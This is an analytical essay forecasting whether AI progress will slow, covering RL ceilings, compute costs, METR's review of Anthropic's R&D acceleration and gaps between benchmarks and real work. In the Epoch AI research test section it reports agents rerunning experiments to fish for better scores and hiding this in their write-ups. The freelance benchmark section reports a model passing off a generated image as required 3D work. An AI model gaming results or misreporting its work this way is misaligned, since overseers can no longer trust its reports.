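OpenAI's releases in late 2025 are a partial test of whether capability can keep rising without better pretraining. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's public index in August and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 in December, a gain of about 15 points a year, although OpenAI's pretraining loss was still about where it had been with GPT-4. The Pro models use more compute per answer, but that does not explain the jump, because GPT-5 Pro had scored only 150.3 in October.

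Loss then began to fall quickly, and the index kept rising at the same pace of about 15 points a year. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March 2026, a gain of 3.5 points in 12 weeks. Gains from RL may have been shrinking by then, with better pretraining making up the difference. But each score is uncertain by several points and 12 weeks is a short time, so this may not have happened.

### Ceilings within an RL run

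Devvrit, Madaan and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, the equivalent of one specialised chip running for about 46 years, to look for a predictable law of RL. They found that a sigmoid describes how a model's pass rate rises towards a ceiling during a run. A simplified version of the curve is

pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) × C / (C + M)

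where C is the RL compute and M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. If a model starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60% and M is 10 units, the pass rate is 24% after one unit of compute, 40% after 10, 56% after 100 and 60% after 1,000. The last tenfold increase brings only about three points.

Different RL methods levelled off at different pass rates, even with similar amounts of compute, so a developer with a poor method cannot make up for it by running the method for longer. This result is more informative than the sigmoid shape alone, which is unsurprising because any pass rate has to level off by 100%.

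This kind of ceiling applies to one base model practising on one set of tasks. Developers can raise it by starting from a better base model. Raschka calls pretraining the foundation for later progress in RL, and by that reasoning the lower losses of 2026 may make further RL more productive. Developers can also add new kinds of tasks, each with an automatic grader. Anthropic has thousands of these practice environments, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). Kaplan cites evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents of unintended model behaviour. RL therefore needs a growing supply of sound environments, much as pretraining needs text. Environments are easy to make for work that a computer can check, but much harder for work whose quality depends on judgement or becomes clear only months later.

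### Progress without better pretraining

Ivanov's estimate implies that progress would roughly halve if pretraining stopped improving. It comes from the same 19 open-weight models, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its loss and release date. At the same loss, a model released a year later scored about 6.9 points higher (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), roughly half the 13.3 points a year that the best open-weight models gained as a group.

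Those 18 months were probably a favourable time for RL, because many developers were still scaling it up from a low base. If Ord is right, the same calculation for 2028 would give a smaller number. But developers who could no longer improve pretraining would move money and researchers into RL, which would push the number up. The data cannot show which effect is larger.

The best public models have gained about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived. At Ivanov's ratio, the leading developers would still gain about seven points a year after a complete halt in pretraining, slightly more than the six points a year gained before reasoning models. Progress would fall much below that only if the gains from RL and longer reasoning also shrank.

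## Compute, money and AI-assisted research as limits on the pace

Developers improve pretraining and RL by adding compute and by finding better methods. They can keep adding compute as long as they have enough chips, electricity and money. Better methods come from research, and AI systems now do part of that research. A lasting slowdown could begin if compute growth or research progress slows, or if developers choose to slow down, as senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed.

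### What continued growth in compute would cost

Training compute for notable AI models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, which uses Epoch AI's estimates. The highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, so the largest training runs were still growing that autumn. But about half of the notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, have no estimate, so the data could miss a recent slowdown.

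If chips each year do 1.4 times as much work per dollar and per unit of electricity as the year before, spending and power for the largest run must roughly triple every year to sustain that growth. The table starts from the $500 million that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave as the cost of a frontier run early that year, and assumes an initial power draw of 0.3 gigawatts. A large nuclear reactor supplies about one gigawatt.

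| Years after early 2026 | Compute (first run = 1) | Cost of the run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $0.5 billion | 0.3 GW |
| 1 | 4.3 | $1.5 billion | 0.9 GW |
| 2 | 18 | $4.7 billion | 2.8 GW |
| 3 | 80 | $14 billion | 8.7 GW |
| 4 | 340 | $44 billion | 27 GW |

Money may not be enough to reach the lower rows. Training chips need fast memory beside them, and only a few companies make either. Building a chip factory takes years, and connecting a large data centre to the grid can too. When one of these runs short, extra spending mostly raises prices until suppliers catch up. A developer can train for longer, but doubling the length of a run makes up for only about seven months of growth in power, and a developer can't keep doubling it without delaying every release.

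Anthropic seems to have needed less compute than this table implies. Most of its 2026 models stayed under 10^26 operations, about a ninth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, and Kaplan wrote in December that better methods had dominated recent gains. Sam McCandlish says compute is a poorer guide to the pace of the frontier than outsiders assume (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) writes that the compute total includes RL, but a reply points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Even so, McCandlish says some of the models below 10^26 advanced the frontier.

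Kaplan's statement is also near the edge of earlier estimates. If compute grows 4.3-fold a year and better methods multiply effective compute by another two to six times, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated, methods account for between a third and 55% of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms. They can account for more than half only near the top of that range, or at a company whose training runs have grown more slowly than average.

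Some methods also help much more at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token. It might save 10% of the compute in a small run and 75% in a run 100,000 times larger. If compute stopped growing, developers would miss out on such gains too. Davidson expects the loss to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute grows too little in that time to explain much of the gains they measure.

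### When investors lose patience

Few companies could cover the costs in the later rows of the table out of profits, so the growth depends on investors, who judge the next model's prospects partly by the last model. A disappointing model can lead them to cut funding, which leaves less compute for its successor and makes another disappointment more likely.

In the simplified example where each tenfold rise in effective compute adds 10 points, fivefold growth in compute adds 7 points a year and threefold gains from methods add about 5, for a total of 12. If new methods become scarcer and add only 2 points, progress falls to 9 points a year, a quarter less. If investors respond by funding only a doubling of compute each year, compute adds 3 points instead of 7, and progress falls to 5, less than half the original pace.

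A fall in investment would take time to slow capability gains, because companies order chips and start data centres well before they use them, and the chips they already have keep working. The slowdown would come a year or more after orders fell, which makes investment one of the few warning signs that could appear before a plateau. Anthropic has filed an S-1, the document a US company publishes before selling shares to the public. Listed companies have to report their finances regularly, so a listing would make such a fall easier for outsiders to see.

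The two plateau scares, in November 2024 and August 2025, did not set off this loop. GPT-6 Astra, the model with the largest estimated training run, came out 13 months after GPT-5, which disappointed many people. But both scares passed quickly because better models followed, so investors have not yet had to decide how to respond to a real slowdown.

Investors might also cut funding while models were still improving quickly if firms stopped raising their AI budgets. Investors want revenue, and nine in ten executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect of AI on employment or productivity. A funding cut would hurt a company like Anthropic less, because its training totals are low and a developer that relies more on methods has less spending to cut.

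### Research effort against harder ideas

Economists often model research as a race between effort and difficulty, because each discovery uses up one of the easier ideas. Let M be the factor by which better methods multiply the value of a developer's compute. In a simple version,

growth rate of M = c × R / M^β

R is research effort, c is a constant, and β sets how quickly the remaining ideas get harder. If β is 1, each doubling of M halves the growth rate that the same effort produces. With effort doubling every year, M also doubles every year. If effort stopped growing, M would still rise, but its first three doublings would take about 1.4, 2.9 and 5.8 years. Methods could plateau this way without reaching a hard limit.

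Effort combines labour with the compute that researchers use to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

research effort = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Ten times more labour with the same supply of chips raises research effort about 3.5-fold, because many of the new ideas can't be tested until chips are available. Ten times more labour and chips raises effort tenfold. A shortage of chips can therefore slow both a company's training runs and its research.

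Until recently, research effort grew because companies hired more people and bought more compute. AI adds a third source of growth, because better methods produce AI systems that are better at research, so part of the research effort grows as methods improve. Whether progress can continue through a slowdown in hiring and investment depends on how large that part is.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

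The best evidence comes from METR, whose investigators worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

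The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's internal capability index. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), or roughly two years of earlier progress in one. Other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes the newest scores less informative.

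When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. The 1.4 figure is more useful for automation forecasts because employers can buy from whichever company leads.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) explains how much depends on unreleased models (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better successors). Someone who looked only at public Claude models could argue that there was a single jump when Mythos arrived and that the rate was otherwise unchanged. The internal models make that argument much harder to defend, and adding the latest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

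Readers cannot check most of the rest. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the key evidence, saying it could help competitors. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety work. One of METR's investigators had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the investigator's work.

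Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore cannot check the finding that bears most directly on whether a slowdown is coming.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company reaches it when progress runs twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that it might soon meet that definition, and Cotra reads METR's report as evidence that the company already has. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, though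 it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR estimated that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, but called this estimate very uncertain. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

Cotra estimated what the doubling would require of Anthropic's researchers. If compute and methods normally contribute equally to progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the total rate to double. If labour and experiment compute matter equally for finding methods, tripling that rate takes nine times the labour, because the rate grows with the square root of labour. Cotra puts this step at four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up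 the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, since people have trouble judging how long their work would have taken without AI.

Tadepalli thinks METR gave AI too much credit. A company whose researchers suddenly produce far more ideas has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them, which also contributes to the speed-up. Under Greenblatt's formula, if labour and research compute both tripled, effort would triple, and compute would account for 45% of the gain, measured in logarithms. Removing 45% of METR's 80% leaves AI with about 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that it accounts for less than half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't contradict this, because a company can expand its experiments without growing its final training runs any faster.

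Others doubt that AI was the main cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts that started in 2024, points out that the overall frontier's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 because of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled and then stayed about constant. Nobody credited coding agents with the first speedup, because agents were still poor. The second may simply have come from Anthropic adopting large-scale RL a year later.

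This explanation fits the smaller speed-up across all developers and METR's view of late 2025, but it fits the events of 2026 less well. Later training was already helping Anthropic by early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet outscored its predecessor at nearly the same pretraining loss. RL also can't explain the faster fall in pretraining loss that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found in OpenAI's data for 2026.

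The two accounts lead to different forecasts. A late arrival of RL gives a one-time speedup, which should fade as RL takes a larger share of compute and becomes harder to scale. AI assistance should keep increasing the pace as models improve. Anthropic's curve should bend upward or downward by the end of 2027, unless growth in its research compute hides the difference.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

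Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated in September that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam still expects very rapid progress compared with almost any other technology, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

The research model gives one way to interpret Naam's estimate. Let r be the share of the extra effort needed for the next doubling of M that the last doubling supplies by improving AI researchers. At r = 1 the feedback loop sustains itself, and above 1 each doubling comes faster than the last. Below 1 the loop only amplifies growth from hiring and new compute, by a factor of 1 / (1 − r). If Naam's estimate means r is between 0.1 and 0.2, AI speeds up the improvement of methods by 11% to 25%.

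METR's figures imply a much stronger feedback loop. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace 1.8-fold. If compute and methods normally contribute equally, methods would then be improving 2.6 times as fast, which corresponds to an r of about 0.6. The figure of 1.4 for all developers gives an r of about 0.4. Both values are well above Naam's range but below 1. But the calculation assumes that progress has settled at a steady, faster pace. If AI assistance jumped once in 2026, part of the speed-up is temporary and r is lower.

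These values also show how AI would soften a slowdown that began with a shortage of money. Suppose β is 1 and hiring and research compute stop growing.

| Strength of the loop (r) | How much longer each doubling of M takes than the one before |
|---|---|
| 0 (no help from AI) | 2.0 times as long |
| 0.15 (Naam) | 1.8 times as long |
| 0.4 (METR, all developers) | 1.5 times as long |
| 0.6 (METR, Anthropic) | 1.3 times as long |

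Progress in methods slows in every row, but when r is 0.6 the slowdown would take several doublings to become severe. The loop may also strengthen as AI takes over more of the work, so r may be higher in 2028 than it is today. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Naam's argument that the loop is weak came six weeks before METR's report and relied partly on data from OpenAI, so the two estimates cover different companies and use different methods.

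### A test of research without human help

Epoch AI tested whether AI models could do a whole research project (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each agent had to invent a technique for the training that follows pretraining, and the technique had to beat Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a strong method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to one chip running for about four months, and no internet access. Neither model had seen the recent paper that introduced SDPO.

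On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and excluded improvements from outside the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Sol's method also appeared to copy existing techniques. Fable's method did not improve performance.

Both models overstated their results. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score. Fable wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A person would therefore have to check every result, which uses up some of the time the agents save.

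By the time Epoch AI finished, newer models had appeared whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, using a partial, unacknowledged copy of the technique. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. These models did not need to think of the idea themselves, so their trouble suggests that carrying out research is a bottleneck, as well as having new ideas.

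This result comes from one task and a handful of models, and Owen and Bye note that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. Still, it is consistent with METR's finding that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

AI can greatly speed up researchers without replacing them, but the work they must still do themselves limits the gain. If people must still spend 20% of their old hours choosing directions and checking results, AI can make them at most five times as productive. To reach Cotra's tenfold figure, that share must fall to 10% or less. A feedback loop that depends on human checking will strengthen only as fast as people learn to trust the results, or as models' reports become more honest.

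### Slowing down on purpose

Developers could also choose to slow progress. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to cross a set level until its own ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Kaplan, who wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit, partly because it doesn't account for RL.

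Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. It refers to a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for companies to coordinate on slowing frontier AI development, and promises outside evaluators access to internal data.

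Limits like these are hard to write well. Larsen and colleagues support a limit on how low a model's loss may go, but point out that a developer could game it. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite loss on ordinary text and could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also think today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human.

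McCandlish says that a compute threshold of 10^26 operations can miss capable models, and Anthropic has recommended since June that rules for large developers start at 10^25. backslashN worries that international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters would fail if developers can train dangerous models on small ones.

For a forecaster, a pause differs from a technical plateau mainly in what happens afterwards. While training is capped, researchers can keep finding better methods that they aren't allowed to use. Larsen and colleagues call this accumulated progress an overhang. When the cap ends, a company can apply all of it at once and return to something close to the old trend. A technical plateau produces no overhang because the better methods don't exist.

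The table compares the two in the simplified example, where progress normally adds 12 points a year. The pause stops all gains for one year while research and chip purchases continue.

| Year | No slowdown | One-year pause, then full catch-up | Pace halves for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 24 | 24 | 12 |
| 3 | 36 | 36 | 18 |
| 4 | 48 | 48 | 24 |

After one year, the paused developer is further behind than the one on a plateau. After two years, the paused developer is back on trend, while the other is a full year behind and falling further back. Full catch-up is an extreme case, because a paused company would lack the stronger models that would have helped with its research, and it might agree to limit that research as well. A cap on pretraining loss alone would slow progress less during the pause, since RL and longer reasoning would continue to bring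 gains.

A forecaster should treat a deliberate pause as a delay of uncertain length and a plateau as a change in the rate of progress. Companies or countries outside a pause agreement would not be delayed, and leaked or stolen methods could speed them up. Public releases would level off in either case, and a company whose models had stalled would have some reason to describe the stall as restraint. Evaluators with access to internal results could distinguish a pause from a plateau by checking whether the company has better methods that it is not using.

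## Whether higher scores carry over to real work

In the 2026 figures, models do far worse on real assignments than on tests, but their results on real assignments are rising quickly. Even so, test scores could keep rising for years while people who use AI at work notice little difference, either because models improve mainly at the kinds of task that tests contain or because they are already good enough at everything those people ask of them. Automation would then stall much as it would if capability had stopped improving, and neither METR's time horizons nor the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would reveal it.

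### Why reinforcement learning favours work that a computer can check

In RL training, a grader has to score a huge number of attempts. If a model makes a million attempts at programming problems and running the tests takes five seconds per attempt, a thousand computers can finish the grading in under an hour and a half. If the attempts were business plans that each took an expert half an hour to judge, the grading would keep 250 experts busy for a year. Experts also disagree with each other, so the model would learn from a less consistent signal. And nobody can grade a choice of research direction until the research is finished, and by then luck and other people's work have affected the result.

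Researchers call a task verifiable if a computer can quickly check whether it succeeded, and open-ended if success depends on judgement or becomes clear only much later. Benchmark designers need cheap and consistent grading, so most of their tasks are verifiable. Naam calls this a selection bias in favour of clear-cut tasks. Tests therefore concentrate on verifiable work, which RL improves fastest, so average test scores probably rise faster than performance across all work.

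Ease of checking may not fully explain where agents do well. Ryan Greenblatt has written that agents do best on software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. A LessWrong post, *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, tested whether simple task properties predict where agents do unusually well and found almost no support for any of them, though limits of the data and method may be to blame. METR has offered two possible reasons why agents do better on MirrorCode, an Epoch AI programming benchmark, than on METR's own tasks. MirrorCode's specifications are precise and checkable, and AI companies may already train on similar problems. If training is the main reason, companies could extend the gains to other work by building more practice tasks. If precise specifications matter most, employers would have to describe their own work just as precisely to get similar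 gains.

### What OpenAI's agents complete

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how well agents do the work people actually give them. In November 2026, it reported how often coding agents finished work from its own researchers without human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

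Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor training runs for problems, but on only 25% of requests to write the code that runs finished models for users. This code is fairly easy to test, so verifiability alone does not explain the difference. It may be harder because it also has to fit into a large existing system and run fast.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes the method before OpenAI updated it for the November comparison. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether each request had succeeded, and sorted the requests by the estimated time a person would have needed. It left out requests with uncertain outcomes, and its chart of success rates omitted any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. In the six months to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

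The researchers chose which tasks to delegate, so the figures reflect their choices as well as the models' ability. If agents succeeded on 80% of easy requests and 20% of hard ones, an increase in the share of easy requests from 5% to 43% would raise the overall success rate from 23% to 46% even if the models had not improved. OpenAI acknowledges that the mix of tasks changed. But its September report found that researchers delegated longer and more high-level tasks as the year went on, which would tend to lower the success rate, so the November figures could just as well understate the improvement.

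The researchers' behaviour suggests that they find the agents useful. At list prices, which OpenAI doesn't pay for its own models, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, 62% more than in September. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that the median respondent in a survey of 101 people would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, though the question was hypothetical. Interviewees also complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop".

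### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Naam uses OpenAI's data, and similar figures that Google published for a Gemini 4 model, to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do. Naam compares the 80% horizon estimated from each company's internal data with the one the same model would probably have on METR's chart, given its ECI score. The horizons based on ECI are 33 times as long as the internal one for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114.

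Naam also compares the internal figures with the best model from any company on 1 September, which has a converted horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal 80% horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. Naam takes the slow growth of OpenAI's horizon since June as a sign that the gap is widening.

The 26.7-hour figure is hard to reconcile with METR's own results. In November METR put the 50% horizon of the best models at about 40 hours. For o3 and GPT-5, the 80% horizon was about a fifth of the 50% horizon. If that ratio still holds, the latest 80% horizon would be about eight hours, or 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. This is only a rough check, because METR's new tasks are more open-ended than the old ones, but it supports Naam's lower ratios.

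It is also relevant to one of the three objections Naam lists, that the ECI may not be the ideal measure for this purpose. ECI scores are uncertain by a few points, which would change a converted horizon by less than a factor of two. The larger risk is that the conversion relies on a relationship observed at much shorter horizons, since METR's earlier tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

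Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. That could explain much of the difference between 33 and 133, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest ECI score on 1 September. It can't explain the 33, which comes from comparing OpenAI's models with their own test scores. Anthropic has published a different measure, which nobody can convert into a task length. By that measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself gave some of the ratings.

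The objection that some tasks are impossible matters more. METR's tasks have a known solution, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that doesn't exist or to get an experiment to work when it never could. The table shows roughly how much this could matter. It applies METR's formula, in which the log-odds of success fall steadily as tasks get longer, to OpenAI's two bands of task length, under three assumptions about how many tasks were impossible.

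| Share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon in March | 80% horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 15% | 17 minutes | 34 minutes | 7 months |
| 30% | 25 minutes | 77 minutes | 4 months |

The first row gives 16 minutes for October, close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios, and shows the same slow growth. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, the horizon would have grown almost as fast as METR's, and Naam's ratio of 33 would fall to about 7. The true share of impossible tasks is unknown, but for monitoring it can't exceed 21%, since agents succeeded at the other 79%. The table also extrapolates a long way from two data points, so lowering OpenAI's 35% to 32% would raise the October figure in the first row from 16 minutes to 28.

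Horizons as short as 12 minutes are also unstable because, as Nguyen and Fithian found, tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. If the same is true of OpenAI's tasks, a small change in the success rate could move the 80% horizon from a few minutes to half an hour. METR's figures could also be off by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated, which would put the ratio anywhere from 14 to 76. METR times people who are new to a project, whereas OpenAI's estimates may refer to its own researchers, who know the code and might work three times as fast. In that case, the ratio would fall from 33 to 11.

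Several of these corrections could apply at once, but they would have to be large to remove the gap. OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. Naam's claim about the level of capability therefore looks sound, but the exact ratio does not.

The claim that the gap is widening is weaker, because it depends on the 80% horizon. At a fixed task length, success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks rose by 1.05 logits in seven months, and success on the longer tasks rose by 1.28, or about 1.8 and 2.2 logits a year. On METR's chart, doubling the horizon every 3.6 months is equivalent to gaining about 1.9 logits a year, if success falls with task length as steeply as it did for GPT-5. So agents have improved at OpenAI's real work about as fast as the benchmark would suggest, subject to the doubts about the mix of tasks.

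If that continues, a forecaster can treat the gap as a delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest pace, and a factor of 7 is about 10 months.

### Tasks that call for judgement

METR's November update included tasks without an automatic check. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers rated none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

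METR's staff design evaluations for a living and have probably already thought of the obvious ideas, so a competent design could still be of no use to them. METR's ratings have also improved, from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied the limits of AI evaluation, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short. Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on hard-to-verify tasks.

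Both tasks resemble parts of research that people still do. High-level planning made up a minimal share of OpenAI researchers' agent use in August.

### Two measures of paid work

Two benchmarks use human judges to compare a model's work with a paid professional's. OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025. The research non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index in October.

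| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, devised by experts in 44 occupations | 240 past freelance projects in 23 fields |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Usual output | Documents and spreadsheets | 3D models, drawings, video, audio |
| What the score counts | Work that judges rate equal to or better than the professional's | Same |
| Best score at launch | Just under 50% | 2.5% |
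| Later best score | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74% on GDPval, but GPT-5.2 scored only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of freelance projects. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) attributes low scores on these projects partly to their length and partly to models' general weakness at work with images and sound. The projects are also closer to real work, because clients had paid for them, whereas experts devised GDPval's tasks for the test. About 5% of GDPval's tasks are set on a date that has since passed, so a model with web access can look up what happened.

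GDPval is running out of room to measure further improvement. Judges preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work in 60% of comparisons and the professional's in 26%, and called the rest ties. For some tasks, the professional's version may already be about as good as anyone could make it, so even a much better model might not clearly beat it.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index are still far from the maximum. Its 240 projects came from 358 freelancers on Upwork, who had charged their clients $144,000 in total, or about $600 per project. The best agent at launch matched the freelancer on six projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the equivalent of 38 projects for Claude Fable 5, 20 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and Import AI (2026) put Fable 5's score slightly higher, at 16.1%.

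Some of that rise came from better testing conditions. The earliest agents had an hour for projects that took freelancers days. By 2026 they had up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out. But Claude Opus 4.5 already had the longer time limit and better software and scored only about 4%, so most of the later gain probably came from stronger models.

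Fable 5 is still a poor substitute for a freelancer. The Center for AI Safety gave it up to $150 of computing per project, and about one result in six was acceptable. A client who used it for every project could therefore spend about $950 per acceptable result, more than the average freelancer charged, and would still have to work out which results to accept. Using it would be worthwhile only for clients who could tell in advance which projects suit the model.

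The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human judges with an AI agent, which it adjusted to match human verdicts on older models and then used on newer ones. The agent accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people had accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator instead of rendering its own crude 3D model. To catch that, a judge had to open the 3D model in the right program.

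OpenAI also relied on an AI classifier, and an error of this kind would inflate the newest models' results most, making progress look faster than it was. OpenAI's outcomes are easier to classify, though, because coding sessions often include test results, and in September the company counted only tasks for which it could find evidence of the outcome. Human checks on a sample would show how reliable its 46% figure is.

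The Remote Labor Index also casts doubt on using hours to measure the difficulty of every kind of work. Success does not fall as projects get longer, and may even rise slightly. Models fail at transcribing music, which a professional can do quickly, but finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. METR's formula assumes that longer tasks are harder, which fits programming. Forecasts that use a time horizon to predict when AI will automate design work rely on a link between length and difficulty that the index did not find in that work.

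### When a better model changes nothing for the user

A user who hands a task to an agent has to check the result, and has to do the work personally if the agent failed. If the work would take the user T minutes, checking takes c minutes and the agent succeeds with probability p, the average saving is

saving = p × T − c

On a three-hour task that takes 20 minutes to check, an agent that succeeds 23% of the time saves the user 21 minutes on average, and one that succeeds 46% of the time saves 63 minutes. Doubling the success rate triples the saving, which may help explain why OpenAI's researchers began using agents so much more. At 90% the user saves 142 minutes, and at 99% only 16 minutes more. The odds of success rise elevenfold from 90% to 99%, but the user gains little unless the model becomes reliable enough to use without checking.

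For some tasks, better models soon stop making much difference. Once a model writes acceptable replies to routine customer emails, a better one can't do much more for the person who sends them, even if it scores higher on every test. That person would notice only a lower price if the old model became cheaper to run. Thousands of ChatGPT users asked for GPT-4o back after a much stronger model replaced it, which suggests that GPT-4o could already handle many of their requests.

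A freelance animator may be in the opposite position. A model saves the animator nothing if no client would accept its videos, and models may improve for several generations before clients would accept any. The same release can therefore look like a plateau to one person and a breakthrough to another.

Users can also respond by delegating harder work, as OpenAI's researchers did. They will keep benefiting from better models as long as their jobs contain harder tasks that the models can do. If the remaining work is mostly deciding what to do and judging the results, the benefit will level off unless models improve at open-ended tasks.

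### Whether the gap is closing

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They still expect rapid progress, but think that changes in people and organisations will influence the pace of AI's effects more than capability will.

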